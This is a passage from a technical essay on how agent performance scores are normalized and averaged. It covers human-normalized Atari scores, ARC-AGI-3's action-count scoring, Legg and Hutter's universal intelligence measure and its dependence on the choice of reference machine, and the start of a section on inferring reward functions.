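Researchers who train game-playing programs have averaged scores across tasks for more than a decade, most often on games for the Atari 2600, a console from 1977. Each game counts points in its own way. A perfect game of *Bowling* is worth 300 points, while the human record for *Video Pinball* is above 89 million. Researchers usually convert each result to a human-normalized score before averaging:

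(agent − random) / (human − random)

A random player scores 0 and a human reference player scores 1, or 100%. This resembles the competence score, with a human in place of the best attainable policy. The gap between human and random play also determines each game's weight in the average.

### The first Atari scales

*The Arcade Learning Environment*, which introduced the software that most Atari researchers use, tried several scales but did not settle on one based on human scores. One of the scales used 37 simple policies. One policy pressed buttons at random, 18 always repeated a single joystick action, and 18 repeated a single action 95% of the time and otherwise acted at random. The worst of the 37 got 0 and the best got 1, so a score above 1 meant that a learning program had beaten every simple policy.

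The top of this scale could be very low. In *Zaxxon*, the best simple policy averaged 2 points and a learning program called LSH averaged 3,365. If the worst simple policy got 0 points, LSH's normalized score was about 1,700. LSH looked far better than its rivals on average, and Bellemare and colleagues attribute this entirely to *Zaxxon*.

Another scale set 0 at the worst score among the learning programs being compared and 1 at the best. Every score then lies between 0 and 1, so no game can dominate the average. But a program can score 1 and still play poorly. BASS, one of the programs, got 1 in *Venture*, although none of them came close to a human's performance.

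Bellemare and colleagues recorded scores from a human beginner who played five episodes of some of the games. They were wary of using people as a reference, because people often play without trying to maximize their score and bring knowledge that a program doesn't have.

### The professional tester

The human scale became standard after 2015, when Volodymyr Mnih's team at DeepMind presented DQN, a program that learned to play from the screen image and the score. The team compared it with a professional games tester on 49 games. The tester practised each game for about two hours and then played around 20 episodes of at most five minutes each, with the sound off. The random player chose a new action ten times a second.

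Later researchers kept the tester's scores as their reference and extended the set to 57 games. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, list the tester's results next to those of a random player. In *Video Pinball*, the random player averages 15,721 points and the tester 17,668, a gap of only 1,947. Agent57, which Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, presented as the first program to beat the tester in all 57 games, averages 992,341. Its human-normalized score is

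(992,341 − 15,721) / (17,668 − 15,721) = 502,

or about 50,000%. The agent really is much better than the tester, but the size of the number comes mostly from the tester's narrow lead over random play. If the zero were 0 points instead of the random player's average, the score would be 56.

In *Tennis*, a program can avoid losing any points by never serving, and Bellemare and colleagues found that this was the best simple policy in the game. The random player loses by 23.92 points on average and the human tester by 8.3, so a program that never serves and ends with 0 points scores (0 + 23.92) / (−8.3 + 23.92), or 1.53, which counts as superhuman. In *Double Dunk*, where refusing to play also avoids losses, the same calculation gives 10.4. Setting the zero at the score of a policy that does nothing would be more demanding in both games, but the tester scores below that, so the human score could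 no longer mark the top of the scale.

Time limits also affect the comparison. Toromanoff and colleagues note that good programs never die in some easy games, such as *Atlantis*, so their scores grow roughly in proportion to the time allowed. A program gets about six times as many points in 30 minutes as in five. Dividing a 30-minute score by a human reference from five-minute episodes therefore gives a ratio that partly reflects the extra playing time.

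### Replacing the tester with world records

Toromanoff and colleagues thought the tester was too weak to support claims of superhuman play. They collected human world records for 58 of the 61 games they used and rescaled scores so that the record was 1 and the random player was still 0. On the old scale, where the tester scores 100%, the median world record is about 4,400% and the mean is about 99,300%.

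Using world records instead of the tester as the reference made strong programs look weak. Rainbow, a successor to DQN, had a median of about 200% and a mean of about 800% relative to the tester. Relative to world records, the same published results gave a median of 4.2% and a mean of 24.1%, and Rainbow beat the record in only two games. Toromanoff and colleagues then retrained Rainbow under stricter conditions, including randomly repeating some of its actions so that it couldn't succeed by memorizing a sequence, and its median fell to 2.6%. Their own program, Rainbow-IQN, reached a median of 3.1% with no practical limit on playing time, which means that in half of the games it covered at most about 3% of the distance from random play to the best human play.

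The mean for Rainbow-IQN was 30.9%, and about a third of that came from three of the 58 games. In *Asteroids*, *Atlantis* and *Defender*, the program was still gaining points after 100 hours, so its score had no natural end. Toromanoff and colleagues capped each of these scores at 200%. Together the three scores add 600/58, or 10.3 percentage points, to the mean, so a different cap would have changed it.

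The choice of human matters just as much for early programs. BASS averaged 665 points in *Seaquest*, against 108 for random play and 156 for Bellemare and colleagues' beginner. It therefore scores 11.6 on a scale where random play is 0 and the beginner is 1. Setting 1 at the professional tester's average of 42,055 points lowers the score to 0.013, and setting it at the record of 999,999 lowers it to 0.0006.

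The next table applies both human references to Agent57. The scores for *Bowling* and *Asteroids* come from a later set of runs in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022).

| Game | Random | Tester | World record | Agent57 | Score with tester at 1 | Score with record at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bowling* | 23 | 161 | 300 | 240 | 1.58 | 0.78 |
| *Asteroids* | 1,009 | 47,389 | 10,506,650 | 105,058 | 2.24 | 0.01 |
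| *Time Pilot* | 3,682 | 5,229 | 65,300 | 405,425 | 260 | 6.52 |
| *Video Pinball* | 15,721 | 17,668 | 89,218,328 | 992,341 | 502 | 0.01 |

Only the 0.78 for *Bowling* is a fraction of the attainable improvement, because the game's maximum score is 300. In *Time Pilot*, the agent improves on random play by more than six times as much as the best recorded human, so the human record is not the maximum attainable score.

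In *Video Pinball*, a bug in the emulator, the software that imitates the console, may put the record out of reach. Toromanoff and colleagues found that the emulator subtracts a million points when the score reaches a million. Agent57's average is just below a million, so the bug may have lowered it and contributed to the agent's score of 0.01.

A human-normalized score is therefore a comparison with one player rather than a fraction of what is possible, and an agent that scores 1 may still be able to improve. Badia and colleagues accept that the tester's scores may underestimate what people can do, but still treat them as a mark of "reasonable performance".

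Some researchers have since pushed for the higher standard. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) gives records for all 57 games and argues that programs remained far from superhuman. *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (2022) counts the games in which a program matches or beats the record. Moving the zero point can't change this count as long as the random player scores below the record, because a program reaches 1 exactly when it reaches the record. But the count treats a program that just misses a record the same as one that plays at random.

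### How each average treats an outlier

A few games with narrow gaps can dominate an ordinary mean, so researchers have tried other ways of summarizing the scores. The differences show up clearly in Agent57's results early in its training, after a billion frames of play. In the first eight games listed in *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, its human-normalized scores, from lowest to highest, were 0.03, 0.19, 0.30, 0.42, 0.47, 0.47, 1.96 and 3.31. (The random and tester scores are again from Toromanoff and colleagues.)

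The common summaries work as follows:

- The median is the middle score, or here the average of the fourth and fifth.
- The capped mean counts every score above 1 as 1 and then averages.
- The interquartile mean drops the lowest quarter and the highest quarter of the scores and averages the rest.
- The optimality gap is the average amount by which scores fall short of a target, with no credit for exceeding it. With a target of 1, it equals 1 minus the capped mean, provided the capped mean leaves negative scores as they are.

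The highest score, 3.31, is for *Atlantis*. By the end of its training, Agent57 scored 217 in that game. The second row of the table uses this later *Atlantis* result and leaves the other seven games unchanged. The last two rows use the original results but change a reference point in every game.

| | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean | Capped mean | Optimality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original results | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
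| Later result in *Atlantis* | 27.6 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Zero at 0 points | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| World record at 1 | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

Progress in one game multiplies the mean by 31 and leaves the other summaries unchanged. The mean is also the most sensitive to the choice of zero. It falls by more than a quarter when the zero moves from random play to 0 points, because random play already earns three quarters of the tester's score in *Atlantis*. Moving the zero shifts the other summaries by about 0.02 or less, but a different human reference changes all of them.

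Capping suits Badia and colleagues' question of whether one program could play every game reasonably well. Earlier programs did extremely well in most games and failed completely in a few. MuZero and R2D2, two of the strongest, beat the tester in 51 and 52 of the 57 games. In an ordinary mean, a score of 10 in one game makes up for a score of 0 in nine others. With a cap at 1, the average rises only if the program improves in games where it is still below the tester. Once it passes the tester in every game, though, its capped mean stays at 1 however much it improves. "Optimality gap" is an awkward name for the same reason, since a program can have a gap of 0 by reaching the target in every game and still be far from optimal.

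The median ignores most of the scores. In the example, the three lowest could all fall to 0 without changing it. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) raise this objection in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* and add a statistical one. Training the same program twice gives different results, and most researchers can't repeat the training many times, because five runs in each of more than 50 Atari games take over 1,000 days on a single graphics processor.

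To measure the effect, Agarwal and colleagues trained five programs 100 times each on Atari 100k, a set of 26 games in which a program gets only two to three hours of play. Researchers had usually reported medians from three to five runs. By drawing small samples from the 100 runs, Agarwal and colleagues could see how much those medians depended on luck. They found that:

- The median was biased as well as noisy. For a program called SPR, the median from 5 runs was on average 0.03 higher than the median from 100 runs. SPR's whole advantage over a rival, DrQ, was about 0.08.
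- Small improvements were hard to detect. When the researchers artificially raised one set of scores by 25%, the median needed about 25 runs to show a reliable difference. A 10% increase needed about 100.
- Part of the apparent progress came from reporting the best result during training instead of the result at the end. The researchers behind a program called CURL had used such a method and appeared to beat an older program, DER. Under equal conditions, DER was better.

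"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends pooling the individual runs from all games and reporting the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the scores. It varies less from sample to sample than the median, which depends on only one or two scores, and a single extreme game has little effect on it. The paper also recommends reporting a confidence interval for each average, using a bootstrap that resamples the runs within each game.

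Under the interquartile mean, a program can fail in nearly a quarter of the games without penalty. In the example, the mean drops *Asteroids* and *Amidar*, where Agent57 was weakest. Agarwal and colleagues suggest also reporting the optimality gap, which counts those failures.

None of these summaries makes a score of 0.5 equally hard to achieve in every game. *Atari-5* (2022), which looked for five games that could stand in for the full set, found that human-normalized scores still differed between games by many orders of magnitude. It also had to clip negative values because some programs scored slightly worse than random play.

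### From random to expert in simulated robotics

Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns from recorded behaviour instead of practising, use a similar scale with a different top. *D4RL* (2020), a widely used collection of such recordings, puts 0 at the average return of uniformly random actions over 100 episodes and 100 at the average return of an expert for the task in question:

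100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return)

*Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses this scale. Its references for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, are −280.18 for random actions and 12,135 for the expert. A program with a return of 5,000 scores (5,000 + 280.18) / (12,135 + 280.18) × 100, or 42.5. Moving the zero to a return of 0 would give 41.2. The change is small because the random return is close to 0 compared with the expert's, whereas in *Video Pinball* random actions score most of what the tester does.

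The meaning of a score of 100 varies between tasks, however. According to *Value Memory Graph* (2022), it is an estimate of the maximum possible score for AntMaze, in which a simulated ant walks through a maze, and for a set of kitchen tasks. For tasks with a robotic hand, it is the performance of a program that first imitated human demonstrations and then practised. An average over both kinds of task therefore combines approximate fractions of what is attainable with comparisons to one particular program, which another program could surpass.

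### Counting actions instead of points

A newer benchmark avoids points altogether. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) tests AI systems on small puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If h is the human reference for a level and a is the number of actions the AI system took, the basic score for completing the level is

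(h / a)²

A system scores 25% on a level if it needs twice as many actions as the human, and 1% if it needs ten times as many. An unfinished level gets 0. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score, the second for 2/15, and so on up to 5/15. A system that completes only the first three levels, using as many actions as the human, gets 6/15, or 40%, for that game. The final score is the average over all games.

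The Foundation limits the credit for beating the human. Without a limit, a system that took 2 actions to finish a level where the human needed 20 would score 100 on that level and outweigh the other levels. The paper caps the ratio h/a at 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow scores up to 1.32, although its text gives the maximum as 115%. *VISTA* (2026), which used the official scoring program, describes a cap of 1.15 on the squared ratio. If the human needs 20 actions and the system 18, the two formulas give 1.23 and 1.15. A separate cap stops a game's total from exceeding the share for the levels completed, so extra efficiency can make up for slow levels but not for unfinished ones.

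*ARC-AGI-3* doesn't subtract a random player's score, and doing so would change little because random play scores zero on nearly every level, the same as doing nothing. The Foundation's threshold for accepting a level was that random play should solve it at most once in 10,000 tries. It tolerates some lucky wins on the introductory levels, one of which random play beats about once in 355 tries, but those levels have the lowest weight.

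The squared ratio still reflects a choice about utility. Suppose two levels have equal weight and the same human reference. System A uses twice as many actions as the human on each level, while system B matches the human on one and uses four times as many on the other.

| | A's scores | A's mean | B's scores | B's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared ratio | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 1, 0.06 | 0.53 |
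| Utility is minus the number of actions, with 0 at five times the human number | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.75 | 1, 0.25 | 0.63 |

B wins on the official scale, although A uses fewer actions in total. The second row uses five times the human number as its zero because the Foundation stops a system at about that point in its official tests. The Foundation chose the square because it wanted a stronger penalty for inefficiency than a simple ratio, which would still give half credit to a system that used twice as many actions as the human. This preference is reasonable, but it is part of the utility function, so changing the zero point can't undo it.

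The human reference is also demanding. Ten members of the public try each game. The Foundation ranks those who complete a level by the number of actions they used and takes the upper median, which is third place when there are four or five finishers. If four of the ten finish a level, in 10, 12, 15 and 30 actions, the reference is 15. The official scoring program would give the four finishers 1.15, 1.15, 1 and 0.25 and the other six 0, for an average of 0.36. So 100% represents a fairly efficient person who completes the level, and an average person could score much lower. It is not the optimum, which the Foundation estimates separately as the fewest actions needed by a player who already knows the rules.

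Low scores also need careful interpretation. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best system, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, though newer systems have scored far higher. A system that solved a fifth of the levels could score even less than 0.50%. If it completed only the first of five levels in every game and used four times as many actions as a human, it would get 1/15 × 1/16, or 0.42%.

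### Who the human is

Many other benchmarks for AI agents have no human reference. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can build working AI agents, calls such baselines rare and adds one of its own. Two people attempted each task with a soft limit of four hours. Their results are meant as points of comparison, not model solutions. The agent did worse than the better of the two people on most tasks. However, the participants could use Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. Setting 1 at their level would therefore compare agents with people working with AI, unlike the Atari scale, where the tester played alone.

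*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Under this standard, developers should describe their human baseline in enough detail to expose such differences. They should report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, and any important differences between the conditions for people and for the AI system. If they have no human baseline, they should explain why.

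Some scales set the top at a human's score and leave the zero at 0 points. *VISTA* reports that AI GameStore, another collection of games, divides a system's score by the median human score and multiplies by 100. If this rule were applied to *Video Pinball*, with the Atari tester as the human, random play would score 89 out of 100.

A simple policy can also do better than the systems under test. *AgentStripes* (2026) cites an audit of four safety benchmarks for AI agents, in which always answering "positive" ranked above several models on one benchmark. If that policy were the zero, those models would have negative scores. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) examined ten widely used benchmarks and found flaws that could misstate an agent's performance by up to 100% in relative terms. When the scoring program accepts failures as successes, changing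 the reference points can't correct the score, because V(π) itself is wrong.

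## Scoring an agent over all computable environments

An average over Atari games depends on the choice of games. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to remove that choice by including every task that a computer could run. Their *Universal Intelligence* (2007) treats intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turns that ability into a single number. The formula has no baseline for individual tasks, so a task with a wide range of rewards counts for more than one with a narrow range.

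### The weighted sum

The universal intelligence of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub>(π)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ. Each environment returns observations and rewards in response to the agent's actions, so it includes the utility function as well as the setting. V<sub>μ</sub>(π) is the expected total reward that π collects in μ.

K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while most long random strings have no description much shorter than themselves. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight, so a complexity of 3 gives a weight of 1/8 and a complexity of 10 gives 1/1,024.

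Infinitely many environments can't all have the same positive weight, since their weights would sum to infinity. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because they consider Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, part of intelligence. For example, most people who see 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10 next, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same numbers and continues with 58.

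Program length depends on the programming language, so the definition also needs a reference machine, which is a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. Switching to another machine changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that makes one machine imitate the other. Legg and Hutter use machines on which no valid program is the beginning of another, which keeps the sum of all the weights at or below 1.

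Every reward lies between 0 and 1, and the total reward in an environment can never exceed 1, even over infinitely many steps. Bounding the total avoids having to choose a constant factor for shrinking later rewards at each step, which is the usual way to keep totals finite. With a factor of 0.95, for example, an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 steps ahead, and some tasks require longer plans.

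*Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) gives an example that meets this bound. A robot sees a ball in one of three cells, chosen at random each time, and presses one of three buttons. The matching button gives a reward of 1/2 on the first try, 1/4 on the second, 1/8 on the third and so on, so a perfect robot gets a total of 1. A robot that always presses the first button has an expected total of 1/3, as does one that presses at random. Only a robot that avoids the matching button every time gets 0.

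*Universal Intelligence* works out how some familiar kinds of agent would compare. An agent that acts at random gets a low score. So does the chess computer Deep Blue, because it fails in almost every environment other than chess. A simple program that records which actions have led to reward in which situations does better than both. AIXI scores highest. It is a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because K is not computable. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) nevertheless uses the measure as its conceptual yardstick, placing human-level AI and superintelligence on a continuum that ends at AIXI.

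### No zero in any single environment

A score of 0 on this scale would mean collecting no reward in any environment, and no policy does that badly. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) discount rewards so that totals stay between 0 and 1. They point out that the computable environments include a "heaven" with a reward of 1 forever and a "hell" with a reward of 0 forever. Every policy collects some reward in heaven and none in hell, so all scores lie strictly between 0 and 1.

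Leike and Hutter also show that Υ is the value of a policy in a single environment that is a weighted mixture of all the others. As on any single task, moving the zero point of the total doesn't change how the agents rank. The ranking can change only if the scorer rescales the environments separately, because that changes their weights. Without rescaling, an environment's influence is proportional to its weight times its raw reward range.

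Suppose environment 1 has a weight of 0.5 and gives every policy a utility between 0.90 and 0.92. Environment 2 has a weight of 0.25 and gives utilities between 0 and 1.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A, raw reward | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.535 |
| Agent B, raw reward | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.600 |
| Agent A, worst policy at 0 and best at 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.575 |
| Agent B, worst policy at 0 and best at 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.150 |

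B wins on raw rewards, because A's lead in environment 1 adds only 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 to its score, while B's lead in environment 2 adds 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075. Rescaling multiplies A's lead by 50 and leaves B's unchanged, so A wins. Subtracting the 0.90 that every policy gets in environment 1, without rescaling, would leave B ahead by 0.150 to 0.085.

The case for the raw sum is that an agent's choices hardly matter in environment 1. *Universal Intelligence* describes an extreme version, a very complex environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. In the raw sum, this environment adds the same amount to every agent's score, so it doesn't affect comparisons between agents. Rescaling gives 0 divided by 0, so the scorer has to leave the environment out. If the rewards vary by a millionth, rescaling gives that difference the environment's full weight.

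But the narrow range in environment 1 may be just a convention. A positive affine transformation can rescale any environment with rewards between 0 and 1 to the range from 0.90 to 0.92, which cuts its influence at a given weight to a fiftieth. The raw sum treats a unit of reward as equally important in every environment, and the common upper limit of 1 is a weak reason to accept that.

Rescaling each environment also makes the maximum score unattainable. For example, suppose two equally weighted environments look the same at the start, but one pays 1 if the first action is "left" and 0 otherwise, while the other does the same for "right". The best policy for each environment scores 1 there, but no single policy can average more than 0.5 over both. AIXI achieves the highest attainable total, which accounts for the agent not knowing in advance which environment it is in.

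### Balancing the rewards

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted a test that people, animals and machines could take in a reasonable time, so it could include only a small sample of environments. They thought Legg and Hutter's weights would produce a poor sample. They estimated that the 16 or so environments with a complexity of at most 4 bits would have about 95% of the weight. On many reference machines, one of the most likely environments would always give the same observation and reward, so it couldn't distinguish between agents.

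They therefore propose two conditions on the environments. First, each environment must be reward-sensitive, meaning that at every point the agent has at least two sequences of actions, within a set number of steps, that lead to different total rewards. This excludes heaven, hell and any trap in which the agent's choices no longer matter. Second, the environments must be balanced in expected score, so that adding up the results makes sense. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) credit Hernández-Orallo and Dowe with the idea that a random agent should score 0.

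Suppose a random policy gets 0.91 in environment 1 and 0.50 in environment 2. Subtracting these amounts gives A a total of 0.5 × 0.01 − 0.25 × 0.20, or −0.045, and B a total of 0.020. A now scores below the random policy overall and B above it, but B still leads by 0.065, as before. If the scorer also divides by the difference between the best policy's score and the random policy's, A wins by 0.40 to −0.45.

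Requiring reward sensitivity doesn't settle the question either, because any difference in rewards meets the condition. Environment 1 can meet it even though its rewards vary by only 0.02. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe mention in a footnote that a scorer could require a minimum difference, which would exclude environments with narrow ranges instead of giving them more weight.

### Pairing rewards with punishments

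Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, obtain a zero point without adjusting any individual environment. They allow rewards from −1 to 1 and pair every environment with a dual in which the sign of each reward is flipped. Every agent also has a dual, which acts as the original would if the sign of every reward it received were flipped. If an agent collects 0.7 in an environment, its dual collects −0.7 in the dual environment.

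The two environments in each pair must have the same weight to cancel. Alexander and Hutter show how to modify a reference machine to ensure this, given a suitable way of encoding histories as bits. Every program on the new machine must begin with the keyword POS or NEG. After POS, the machine runs the rest of the program as usual, and after NEG, it runs the rest with all rewards reversed. Each environment and its dual then have shortest programs of equal length.

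Their symmetry theorem states that on such a machine, an agent's dual has the same score with the opposite sign:

Υ(dual of π) = −Υ(π)

An agent that ignores rewards is its own dual, because reversing the rewards doesn't change what it does. Its score therefore equals minus itself, so it must be 0. This applies to agents that act at random, repeat the same action forever, or react only to observations. If such an agent earns 0.5 by luck in one environment, it earns −0.5 in the dual environment.

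This zero applies to each pair as a whole, whereas a balanced environment has its own zero. In the example, the dual of environment 1 gives every policy a reward between −0.92 and −0.90. The 0.90 cancels, but the range in each environment is still 0.02, so A's skill in environment 1 has as little influence on the symmetric measure as it had on the raw sum.

On Legg and Hutter's original 0-to-1 scale, the equivalent convention puts the random policy at 1/2. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls this choice natural. The two conventions differ only by a positive affine transformation, so they rank agents identically.

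Allowing punishments requires care in choosing the zero point for rewards. Subtracting 1 from every reward doesn't change the best policy if the agent has to keep playing, but it can change it if the agent is able to quit. Alexander and Hutter compare two slot machines, one that always pays between 0 and 1 dollars and one that always pays between −1 and 0. A player should never leave the first and should leave the second at once. Quitting is one of the player's available policies, and its value is 0 only because the designer chose to give no reward after the game ends.

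A negative score means an agent collects more punishment than reward. Alexander and Hutter consider taking the absolute value, which would give full credit for consistently doing the wrong thing, as in the true-or-false exam. They regard both versions as valid measures of different abilities. However, a measure of competence at a stated goal has to keep the sign.

### A different machine, a different ranking

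Changing the reference machine changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits, but K is an exponent in the weights, so a few bits can make a large difference. Suppose that on another machine the shortest program for environment 2 has 6 bits instead of 2. Its weight falls from 0.25 to 0.016, and the raw totals become 0.465 for A and 0.459 for B, which reverses the ranking without any rescaling.

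Leike and Hutter prove that such reversals can be arbitrarily extreme. They take an existing set of weights, give nearly all the weight to one rigged environment, and divide the small remainder, ε, among all the environments in their old proportions. Every computable environment keeps some weight, so the new weights still qualify as universal.

The environment rigged against AIXI sends any agent that takes AIXI's first action to hell and all other agents to heaven. If ε is 0.01, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99.

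Whoever chooses the weights can also bring the score of any computable policy, even one that does nothing, as close as they like to the maximum. They do this by putting enough weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy and never gives reward again once the agent departs from it. An AIXI built with such weights sticks to that policy because it expects to lose all future reward if it departs, and it can score close to the minimum when another machine supplies the weights for the test.

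Normalizing each environment would not prevent any of this. The environment in which AIXI fails already gives 0 to the worst policy and 1 to the best, so setting the zero point at the worst policy's score changes nothing. Setting it at a random policy's score makes the result more extreme. With ten possible actions, a random agent reaches heaven 90% of the time, and AIXI's normalized score in that environment is (0 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.9), or −9. Rankings of normalized scores also reverse in less contrived cases. If the shortest program for environment 1 has 4 bits instead of 1, the rescaled totals are 0.138 for A and 0.150 for B, so B ranks above A.

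Normalization can remove rewards that every agent gets. Alexander and Hutter note that on some machines every agent has a positive score, because one heavily weighted environment gives them all a reward of 1.

If no reward comes before AIXI's first action, a symmetric machine blocks the trick against that action, because the agent can't tell the rigged environment from its dual and its results in the two cancel. The trick works again if the agent first receives a reward that differs between the two. For example, an agent might go left after a small reward and right after a small punishment. A rigged environment opens with a reward of 0.01, then takes away 0.99 for going left and gives 0.99 for going right, so the agent ends with −0.98. The dual opens with −0.01, then gives 0.99 for left and takes away 0.99 for right, so the agent ends with −1. If this pair has nearly all the weight, split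 equally, the agent scores about −0.99, and an agent that does the opposite scores about 0.99. An agent that always goes left still scores 0.

Excluding traps makes rigging harder but not impossible. Hell could still meet the basic condition of Hernández-Orallo and Dowe if the agent's actions there decided between rewards of 0 and 0.001.

Rigged machines are hard to rule out because there is no accepted definition of a natural machine, though Leike and Hutter agree that the ones in their proofs are unnatural. Requiring that a short program translate between the chosen machine and a standard one would still leave the standard machine to be chosen. The requirement may also exclude little, since the machine that favours a chosen policy can imitate the original machine with about 7 extra bits when ε is 0.01.

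*Universal Intelligence* acknowledges that the relative intelligence of two agents can change with the machine, but expects the effect to be small for highly capable agents and simple machines. Alexander and Hutter suggest that this dependence could be useful, since scores based on a machine on which chess-like environments have short programs would measure chess ability. That is a sensible way to build a specialized test, but anyone who does this can no longer claim to have avoided choosing the tasks.

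In *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, Hernández-Orallo (2014) calls the weighting a "metadefinition" that can yield virtually any performance measure. The fixed number of bits is negligible for an environment with a long description, he explains, but environments with short descriptions have most of the weight. He would instead weight tasks by difficulty, meaning the complexity of an acceptable solution. A complicated environment that gives every agent the maximum reward would then count as easy, because doing nothing solves it. He also considers defining difficulty by a random agent's expected score, but finds that this only supplies a baseline. His proposal still needs a reference point within each task, because it needs a threshold for what counts as acceptable.

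*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) approves of the attempt to relate intelligence to decision-making in many environments but rejects the use of Occam's razor to justify the weights. Vanessa Kosoy's alternative measure, described in a later section, keeps a preference for short programs but applies it to the policies used for comparison.

### Running an approximate test

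Legg and Veness turned the definition into a working program called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. They avoid computing K by generating random programs and treating each one as an environment. If a program's bits come from coin tosses, a given 10-bit program appears once in 1,024 draws on average, so simple environments appear more often without explicit weighting. The agent's score is its average result over the sample.

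Legg and Veness use a reference machine that runs BF, a minimal programming language with eight symbols, to which they added a symbol for random numbers. At each step the program reads the agent's recent actions and writes a reward and an observation. Rewards are scaled to between −100 and 100. Legg and Veness stop and discard any program that runs for more than 1,000 computation steps between actions. They also discard any program that lacks an instruction to read the agent's actions or one to write an output. Discarding these programs removes some, but not all, of the environments in which the agent's behaviour makes no difference.

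The first bit of each program determines whether the rewards are negated. This puts the random agent at 0, just as Alexander and Hutter's later POS and NEG keywords do. Legg and Veness also run every sampled program both ways, which makes the estimate less noisy because good luck in one version tends to offset bad luck in the other.

They tested a random agent, a program that only tracks the average reward of each action, three versions of Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, and MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI. Most agents faced 10,000 sampled environments. With 100,000 steps per environment, the scores were in the expected order, from the random agent at 0 to MC-AIXI at the top. On shorter runs, MC-AIXI did worse relative to the other agents, apparently because it learns slowly, while the others kept their order. Which agent appears more intelligent can therefore depend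 on the length of the test.

The results changed little when Legg and Veness varied the number of symbols on the machine's tape or swapped the order of reward and observation. This is mildly reassuring about the choice of machine, but all the variants used very similar versions of the same simple language. Legg and Veness describe the result as a single data point and call for tests on other machines. AIQ does not rescale each environment's reward range, so an environment in which good play adds 2 points has a hundredth of the influence of an equally likely one in which it adds 200.

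More recent work has partly shifted its focus from the measure to the agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that a bad choice of weights can prevent AIXI from ever learning to act optimally, and that adding exploration can help. Exploration helps an agent recover from false beliefs about its environment, but the ranking still depends on which weights the scorer uses.

*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), which relates intelligence to energy use, replaces the infinite sum with a finite list of tasks. Each task has a weight for its difficulty and a performance score from 0 (failure) to 1 (task satisfied). This makes the sum computable, but the result depends on how failure is defined. If failure in environment 1 means a reward of 0, agent A's score of 0.92 and agent B's 0.90 are unchanged, and B wins overall. If failure means doing no better than the worst policy, and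 satisfying the task means matching the best, A's score there becomes 1 and B's becomes 0, and A wins overall.

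## Inferring which utility functions fit an observed policy

Someone watching an animal, a customer or a trained program can often see the behaviour but not the goal. If the observer assumes that the agent's competence score is at least some threshold τ, such as 0.6, they can rule out every utility function that gives the observed policy a lower score. The remaining functions form the compatible set. Which functions it contains depends on the zero point, because the distance from zero point to ceiling differs between utility functions. The same dependence made the cleaning robot look better at saving its battery on one scale and better at cleaning on another.

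### Rewards that make a policy optimal

A reward function gives a number for each action in each situation, and reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the reward function from the policy of an agent, usually called the expert. More than one reward function fits the policy, however long the observer watches. For instance, a reward of 0 for everything makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour.

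*Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) describes how theorists since 2021 have looked for every reward function that fits an expert's policy instead of just one. These functions form the feasible reward set, which contains every reward function under which the expert's policy is optimal, so that V(π) = V\*. This definition needs no zero point, because an optimal policy scores 1 wherever the zero is.

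But this definition excludes a reward function even if the observed policy is only slightly suboptimal under it. In an example from Lazzati and colleagues, a person chooses a muffin over a cake or a soup. One candidate reward function assigns 0.99 to the muffin, 1 to the cake and 0 to the soup, and another assigns 0, 1 and 0. The feasible set excludes both because the cake scores higher than the muffin, although the muffin is a very good choice under the first and one of the worst under the second.

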